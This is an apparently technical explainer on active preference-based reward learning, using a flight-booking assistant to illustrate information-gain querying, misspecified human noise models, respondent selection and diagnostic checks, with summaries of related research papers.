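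If some question is worth more than it costs, asking it is better than stopping. But asking can also be better when no question by itself is worth its cost, because a learner can choose its second question after hearing the first answer. Their proof that the rule is optimal doesn't cover this case, because it fixes all the later questions in advance.

For example, suppose the traveller would pay 4 dollars for exactly one thing: an aisle seat instead of a window seat, a window seat instead of an aisle seat, a vegetarian meal instead of a standard one, or a standard meal instead of a vegetarian one. The four are equally likely and β is 1. The assistant has three possible questions:

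- Aisle or window? (0.435 bits)
- Vegetarian or standard meal? (0.435 bits)
- Would you rather choose your seat or your meal, and have the other assigned at random? (0.473 bits)

If each question carries a penalty of half a bit, the assistant asks nothing under this rule. But if it asks the third question and then follows up on whichever she picked, the follow-up provides 0.766 bits. The two answers together provide 1.239 bits, which is more than their total penalty of 1 bit.

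The same difficulty affects their other guarantee, that a learner which always picks the best next question soon learns nearly as much as one with the best overall plan. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, acknowledge that no such guarantee holds when questions depend on earlier answers. They cite Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), who in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* studied a learner that only needs to identify the class of the right hypothesis. With n hypotheses, always picking the test that gives the most information about the class can take on the order of n/log n times as many tests as the best plan, because some tests reveal little unless they are combined, like the seat-or-meal question and its follow-up.

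Golovin and colleagues offer an alternative algorithm with a guarantee. It considers every pair of hypotheses from different classes and picks the test expected to separate the most pairs, weighted by probability. Classes are useful for the assistant too, because information gain counts all information about the reward, even information that affects no booking. Whether the red-eye penalty is $3 or $6 doesn't matter if daytime flights never cost more than $2 extra. Still, Myers and colleagues kept using information gain, because it works well in practice and the cases where it does badly are contrived.

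A wrong noise model seems a more ordinary danger. All these calculations use the choice model to predict answers, and Bıyık and colleagues say that its accuracy limits their method. Suppose the assistant assumes β = 5 when the traveller's β is 1. It expects to gain 0.993 bits from the 7.50-dollar question, and after one answer it is more than 99.9 percent sure of her reward. It calculates that less than a hundredth of a bit of uncertainty remains, so it stops even if questions are almost free. But she answers that question wrongly 18 percent of the time, and a second question might have exposed the mistake. Ghosal and colleagues found that a wrong β can harm both the choice of questions and the interpretation of answers when they tested the two separately.

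### Telling the respondent what the question is for

The learner may already have some evidence about the reward, such as demonstrations, before it asks any questions. If the person neglected some features when giving this evidence, the posterior can be confidently wrong about those features, and the learner then uses its first few questions to correct the error. Merker, Walker and Bobu (October 2026) try to avoid wasting questions this way in *Asking Smarter Questions*.

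The method first sorts the features into those the person taught well, those she neglected, and those irrelevant to the task. It uses statistical patterns in the demonstrations to separate the first two groups and a language model to identify the third. The learner keeps what it inferred about the weights of the well-taught features, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and treats the weights of the irrelevant ones as near zero. Questions about the neglected features then tend to have the highest information gain, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about their weights.

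The robot can also tell the person which features it is unsure about and ask her to focus on them. The likelihood then has a separate β for each feature. β keeps its ordinary value for the features she was asked to focus on and is zero for the others, as if she had ignored them.

In simulations of a robot arm carrying a utensil or a cup of coffee, the corrected starting point beat the standard method by 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten, measured by the true reward of the trajectories that the learner ranked highest. The largest gain in any setting was 30.8 percent, after four questions. Explanations gave less consistent results. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, explanations helped at first, but performance declined with more questions because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

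Twelve people took part in the user study. Each answered ten questions on each of two tasks under four conditions, with and without the corrected starting point and with and without explanations. The corrected starting point and the explanations each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and using both worked best. Explanations also lowered the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. Participants didn't significantly prefer them, though, and one was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others.

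This is good evidence that people can follow such instructions, but weaker evidence that the method learns what people want. The experimenters told participants the four objectives and showed them examples of good behaviour. The demonstrations came from a simulated person, and the learner received the correct sorting of features instead of inferring it.

The explanation also changes the noise model, and the learner misinterprets the answers if the respondent doesn't comply. Suppose the assistant says it is unsure about red-eyes and asks the traveller to focus on them. If she ignored price, she would pick B over A 95 percent of the time under r2 and 50 percent under r1. But suppose r2 is right and she considers price anyway, as she would when booking. She then picks B about 73 percent of the time, for example in 8 of 11 independent answers. Because the assistant assumes she ignored price,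 it treats these answers as evidence for r1, by about 7 to 1. With the ordinary likelihood, they would have favoured r2 by about 57,000 to 1.

### When a less reliable person is the better one to ask

When several people can answer for the same reward function, someone less reliable can be more useful to ask than the person with the highest β, because his mistakes show how large the reward gap is. Freedman and colleagues noticed this with their simulated professors, and *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) examines when it happens.

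Suppose three people share the traveller's preferences and have β values of 0.2, 1 and 5. The assistant will ask one of them the original query. The table shows the information gain in bits from asking each person, both when the assistant is choosing between r1 and r2 and when it already knows that the traveller minds red-eyes but not whether the penalty is 3 or 6 dollars.

| Respondent's β | No penalty or 3 dollars? | 3 dollars or 6? |
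|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.108 |
| 5 | 0.971 | 0.003 |

The most reliable person is by far the best one to ask for the first problem. She is nearly useless for the second, because she picks B more than 99 percent of the time whether the penalty is 3 or 6. The person with β = 1 is more useful there, picking B 73 percent of the time if the penalty is 3 and 98 percent if it is 6. The least reliable person is a poor choice for both problems because his answers are nearly random.

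This agrees with Barnett and colleagues' findings. When the learner's belief about the gap is centred on zero or very wide, a higher β is more informative because the learner mainly needs to find out which option is better. A lower β is more informative once the learner has identified the better option and has a fairly narrow range of possible gaps. One of their two criteria for choosing a respondent is to minimise expected log loss, which is equivalent to maximising information gain.

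They also warn, rightly, against using volume removal to choose people. Their reason is that a higher β removes more volume, but the formula for the expected volume implies nearly the opposite. A respondent with β = 0 answers at random, which makes every answer equally likely, just as identical options do, so that respondent always attains the maximum.

In one simulation, a learner inferred three weights for recommending restaurants by querying 21 simulated respondents with β values from 0 to 4. The learner was given each respondent's exact β. Over 100 questions, choosing the respondent whose answer was expected to leave the least error produced more accurate weights than always asking the most reliable respondent. The learner chose respondents with high β at first and those with lower β as its belief narrowed.

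The large scale of the rewards favoured the less reliable respondents. Weights ran from −10 to 10 and two of the features from 1 to 10, so by a rough calculation the rewards of two random restaurants typically differed by 20 or 30 units. At β = 4, a respondent almost never errs unless the gap is below about 1 unit. If the real people available already make many mistakes, the learner has less reason to seek out a less reliable respondent.

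Barnett and colleagues also chose the questions at random, to isolate the effect of choosing the respondent. An assistant that can set the fares can do better by raising the price of the daytime flight to 10.50 dollars. Someone with a penalty of 3 then prefers the red-eye by 1.50 dollars, and someone with a penalty of 6 prefers the daytime flight by the same amount. The respondent with β = 5 now provides 0.993 bits, and the one with β = 1 provides only 0.315. Asking a less reliable person therefore makes most sense when the learner can't adjust the options or when that person costs less to ask, which Freedman and colleagues allow for by giving each respondent a separate cost.

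## Checking the noise model against the answers

The assistant uses its noise model to choose questions, interpret answers and decide when to stop asking, so an error in the model affects all three. The traveller's answers can reveal some errors, and the assistant can run the simplest checks without knowing anything about her reward.

### Repeats, swapped order and cycles

Asking the same question twice measures how noisy her answers are. If r2 is right and β is 1, she picks B in the original query 73 percent of the time, so two independent answers agree 61 percent of the time (0.731² + 0.269²). If she instead gives the same answer in 19 of 20 such repeats, β may be higher than 1, she may be remembering her first answer, or she may have a consistent reason that the model omits, such as a preference for the nearer airport. Spacing out the repeats makes memory less likely. Repeating the question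 can't reveal a consistent mistake, because a traveller who overlooks the overnight departure both times gives the same wrong answer twice.

Swapping the order of the options reveals a steady bias towards whichever flight is listed first. Suppose she picks B 88 percent of the time when it is listed first and 50 percent when it is listed second. The log-odds are 2 and 0. If being listed first adds a fixed amount to an option's log-odds, the average of 1 is β times the reward gap, and half the difference, also 1, is the effect of position. If the assistant randomised the order but didn't model position, it would see her pick B 69 percent of the time overall. That has log-odds of 0.80, so the assistant would underestimate the gap by 20 percent. Swapping the order also doesn't reveal a bias that stays with an option wherever it is listed, such as one caused by an eye-catching airline logo.

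With three flights, her answers can form a cycle: X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. A single cycle isn't evidence against the softmax. If the flights are equally good, a quarter of triples form a cycle by chance. If their rewards are 2, 1 and 0 dollars and β = 1, 13 percent do. But the softmax implies that the two directions of a cycle are equally common, because the log-odds of the three preferences in a cycle sum to zero.

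In the earlier example where β varied from pair to pair, one direction around the cycle has a probability of 21 percent and the other 3 percent. No single reward function with a single β can produce an imbalance like this. However, comparing the two directions can't detect a β that is too high or too low for every pair alike. It also can't detect a liking for a logo, because that acts just like a reward.

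### Choice rates by reward gap

The next check compares, for each gap size, how often she picks the better option with the rate the model predicts. Suppose the assistant asks her 400 calibration questions about daytime flights, where it knows the gaps, and the maximum-likelihood β for her answers is 0.94.

| Fare difference | Correct answers out of 100 | Predicted, β = 0.94 | Predicted, β = 1.5 and a 12 percent lapse rate |
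|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 dollars | 66 | 61.5 | 65.8 |
| 1 dollar | 78 | 71.9 | 77.9 |
| 2 dollars | 90 | 86.8 | 89.8 |
| 4 dollars | 94 | 97.7 | 93.8 |

With a single β, the model predicts too few correct answers at the three smaller gaps and too many at the largest. A chi-squared test gives p = 0.02, and the last row contributes most of the misfit. Comparing only the overall rates would miss the problem, because she is right 82 percent of the time and the model predicts 79.5 percent. Accuracy that levels off below 100 percent suggests lapses, and a model with a lapse rate fits all four rows. If she had been right less than half the time in some row, neither a lapse rate nor any positive β could explain it, and the assistant would have to look for a bias.

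A row can also match the prediction by accident. Her 78 correct answers at 1 dollar could come from getting 95 percent right in her own currency and 61 percent right in a foreign one. The assistant should therefore split the table by anything that might make questions harder.

For questions about red-eyes, the assistant doesn't know the gaps and has to calculate them from its inferred reward. The table then tests the reward and the noise model together, and a mismatch doesn't show which is wrong. A match is also weaker evidence, because doubling β and halving every gap would give the same predictions. The assistant should at least make its predictions before it sees the answers, since a model nearly always looks good on the data used to fit it.

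### Answers outside the assumed choice set

If the traveller answers "neither, I'll take the train", her choice is impossible under the model. As Freedman and colleagues note, this exposes the mistake at once, and the learner can then fall back on a safe baseline policy. For example, the assistant might book nothing until she confirms it.

This check works only if she can give such an answer. An assistant that offers only two buttons will never fail the check, so it should add a third for "something else". The check also can't detect options that the assistant wrongly assumes she considered. In the earlier example, the assistant wrongly included flight D in her choice set and concluded that she liked B's airline.

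### Why good prediction is not enough

One model can predict answers better than another model and still be worse for inferring the reward. Milli and Dragan prove this with an example that has two candidate rewards, three possible answers (called x, y and z here) and nine observations in which the correct reward is known.

| Right reward | Answer | Times observed | Probability under model 1 | Probability under model 2 |
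|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | x | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| First | y | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Second | y | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Second | z | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The predictive likelihood is the probability of the answers given the right rewards. It is (2/3)⁶(1/3)³, or 0.0033, for model 1 and (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵, or 0.0008, for model 2, so the answers are four times as likely under model 1.

The inferential likelihood is the probability that the learner gives to the right rewards after seeing the answers. Under both models, x and z identify the reward with certainty, so only the three y answers matter. Starting from even odds, a learner with model 1 stays at one half after each y and scores (1/2)³ = 0.125. A learner with model 2 gives the second reward a probability of two thirds and scores (1/3)(2/3)² = 0.148, so it infers better. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, which would give 0.099 and reverse the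 result, but the data contain only three y answers, so it should be 2.)

The example relies on a wrong prior. The learner starts from even odds, although the second reward is right in six of the nine cases. Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly, but model 2's error happens to offset the error in the prior. With prior odds of 2 to 1 for the second reward, model 1 scores 0.148 and model 2 scores 0.128, so model 1 is better at both predicting answers and inferring the reward.

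Even with the right prior, a model that predicts answers better can infer the reward less accurately, because inference depends only on the relative probability of an answer under each reward. Suppose B appears twice in the traveller's list and she always clicks the upper copy. One model has the correct β of 1 but gives the two copies equal probability. This halves the probability of her click on B under both rewards, so the error cancels and the model still gives r2 the correct probability of 0.860 after she picks B. Another model correctly gives the lower copy zero probability but uses β = 0.2. It predicts her clicks better, with an average log score 0.13 per answer below a perfect model's, compared with 0.29 for the first, but it gives r2 a probability of only 0.578 after she picks B.

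The mixed model that Milli and Dragan tried in the tile experiment had a similar flaw. It fitted people's routes better but did not improve the learner's inferences. To measure inferential likelihood directly, a learner needs answers for which it knows the right reward, such as calibration answers. It could also fit its noise model to maximise that likelihood, but Milli and Dragan warn that this is much harder because the formula sums over every candidate reward.

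### When no candidate reward is right

A low fitted β usually suggests a careless respondent, but she may also be carefully pursuing something outside the learner's list of candidate rewards. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) use β to test for this second possibility. The learner infers β jointly with the reward and raises a flag if the most probable β is below a chosen threshold under every candidate. All the weight vectors have length 1, since otherwise a low β under one candidate might only reflect its larger scale.

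In a test of this, twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's candidate rewards covered efficiency and the distances to the table and to a laptop. When people had to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave a high β for the right candidate. When they had to keep it away from their own bodies, a goal that no candidate included, the posterior spread over all the candidates at the lowest values of β.

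Two other tasks showed the limits of the test. With a different starting position, some of the routes that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The robot then became confident that the laptop was what mattered, so it missed the problem. In the other task, people had to keep the cup close to the table. The robot's formula favoured lowering the cup to table height at once, but most people lowered it gradually. Single demonstrations therefore looked noisy even though the right candidate was on the list. The robot identified that candidate when it combined all twelve demonstrations.

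Suppose the traveller picks whichever flight lands nearer her house 95 percent of the time, and neither r1 nor r2 mentions airports. If cheap and expensive flights use the nearer airport equally often, and so do red-eyes and daytime flights, her choices look unrelated to both rewards, and the fitted β is close to zero under each. But if only daytime flights use the nearer airport, r2 explains her choices well, and the test doesn't detect that r2 omits airports.

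Repeated questions help to distinguish her from a careless traveller. Someone who answers at random gives the same answer to a repeated question half the time, while this traveller does about 90 percent of the time. If 18 of 20 repeats match, carelessness is a very poor explanation, since random answers would match at least that often only about twice in 10,000 tries. She could still be consistent because she remembers her earlier answers or favours the first option, so the assistant should also space out the repeats and swap the order of the options.

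Calibration questions provide separate evidence. If she reliably picks the cheaper of two daytime flights to the same airport, she isn't careless in general. If her calibration answers are good but her repeated answers about red-eyes disagree, she probably finds those questions hard or hasn't made up her mind. The assistant can't always be sure, because a feature missing from the model that changes between repeats, such as her mood, looks just like noise.

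### How much error the inference tolerates

No noise model will be exactly right, so it matters how much harm a small error can do. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan prove a pessimistic and an optimistic result about a learner that picks the reward weights with the highest likelihood. They measure the error in the noise model by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

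The pessimistic theorem applies when the possible actions form a continuum. For any set of observations and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as you like, in every situation and under every reward, but the squared error between her true weights and the inferred ones is more than half the largest possible value. The observed actions are her most likely ones, so the error does not require unusual behaviour.

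The proof raises the probability density in tiny intervals around the actions the learner observed. The intervals are so narrow that the two distributions barely differ overall, but all the learner's data fall inside them. The theorem doesn't cover a choice between two flights, which has no such intervals, but it could cover a slider that moves continuously. Hong and her co-authors consider it unlikely that a person would behave this way in practice.

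The optimistic theorem needs two conditions. A single reward must fit best, and the log-likelihood must curve downwards in the weights by at least some amount c > 0 everywhere, for both the person's real behaviour and the learner's model. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\!\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big) \right]$$

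Here θ* are the true weights and θ̃ the inferred ones, and π* is how the person behaves and π̃ is the learner's model of her. The average on the right is over the situations s that she meets, so the model can be badly wrong about situations that never arise without affecting the average.

With unlimited data, only the learner's own model has to meet the curvature condition. This is useful because a learner can check the curvature of its own model but not of a person. The inferred weights fit the data better than the true weights by at least c/2 times the squared error. That advantage can't exceed the KL divergence on the right, because no model fits better than the person's real probabilities. A Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward meets the condition on average if the weights are bounded and the questions are varied enough to involve every weight.

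The constant c can be very small. Suppose the assistant has to infer only the red-eye penalty, which is really 3 dollars, and it assumes β = 0.5 when the true value is 1. From many answers to the original query, it infers 4 dollars, an error of 1 dollar. The theorem limits the error to 1.04 dollars if the assistant considers only penalties from 0 to 4 dollars, but to 3.45 dollars if it considers penalties up to 10 dollars. The noise model is equally wrong in both cases. The second limit is looser because nearly every answer is B at large penalties, so the likelihood is almost flat there.

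Hong and her co-authors also tested the relationship in small grid worlds and in a game about landing a spacecraft. The simulated people were short-sighted, misunderstood the physics or were still learning. In each case, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward. For a test with human data, they trained a program to imitate the pooled play of ten people. As they moved the learner's model step by step from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the reward error shrank. These results are encouraging, but the learner had only one unknown number to infer in each task, and the test with human data used the imitation in place of real people.

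The bound applies to the weights but not to the behaviour that results from them. According to the paper, a small disagreement about the reward causes a large loss in some environments, so no general bound on performance is possible without knowing which environment the learner will act in.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate treat the question more broadly, looking for necessary and sufficient conditions for each standard model of behaviour to withstand an error. Their sequel, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), examines how far the inferred reward can be from the true one, with separate results for small changes in the observed behaviour and for wrong parameter values. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds the ambiguity that remains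 even when the model is right, which the optimistic theorem excludes by requiring a single best fit. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites both Skalse and Abate's first paper and the work by Hong and her co-authors as evidence that reward inference can be "highly brittle".

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the optimistic results to a demonstrator whose behaviour fits a reward close to the true one, for example because she is slightly mistaken about the goal or is more random than the learner assumes. Its guarantees still hold, with larger constants, and the learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour would. The guarantees don't cover a demonstrator who never errs, because the method needs some randomness to identify the reward.

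*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies comparisons in which the learner has slightly wrong descriptions of the options. Its error bound has a term that the ordinary Bradley-Terry setting lacks. Suppose flight B carries a 1-dollar baggage fee that the traveller sees and the assistant doesn't. At a penalty of 3 dollars she is indifferent between A and B, so the assistant infers a penalty of 2 dollars, and repeating the question will not correct the error.

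### What to do when a check fails

If the swaps show a pull towards the first option, or accuracy levels off below 100 percent, the assistant can add a position effect or a lapse rate to the noise model. It should add only parameters it can estimate from the answers, since with a separate β for every pair, almost any reward would fit them. *Supervised Reward Inference* cites a related result that, without limits on how rewards produce behaviour, any fixed method can do very badly in at least one case. Learning the whole behaviour model from data is possible in principle, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that an earlier attempt ran into significant practical difficulties.

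When answers to a repeated query differ, asking again in a clearer format is a better first step. The assistant can also flag the feature it is uncertain about, as in the study by Merker and colleagues. In their simulations, however, a learner that wrongly flagged a well-taught feature started out worse and recovered only after enough new answers.

If the traveller's answers are consistent but β is low under every candidate reward, the assistant needs more candidates. It can ask her what else mattered, add a reward that includes airports, and recompute the posterior from all her stored answers, not just the new ones. If the new candidate is right, β should rise to about its calibration value, and the candidate should also predict answers that weren't used to suggest it. Bobu and colleagues warn that a learner that keeps adding candidates may overfit the most recent behaviour.

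Until the assistant has fixed the problem, it can limit how it uses the suspect answers. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with a person should stop and ask for clarification, while one that gets occasional corrections could ignore those it can't explain. Joint inference partly discounts suspect answers automatically. If β is zero under every candidate reward, every answer is equally likely whatever the reward, so the posterior equals the prior.

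They tested a version of this with twelve other people, who pushed a robot arm to correct its path. The robot estimated β from how efficiently each push changed the features it knew about, and learned less from inefficient pushes. When people corrected a feature it didn't know about, the robot had lower regret than one with a fixed β (p = 0.001). When they corrected a feature it did know about, regret did not differ significantly. People noticed less unwanted learning but did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task. A robot that ignores a correction also doesn't learn from it what the person wanted. For the traveller, the cautious choice is to show her both flights and let her book.
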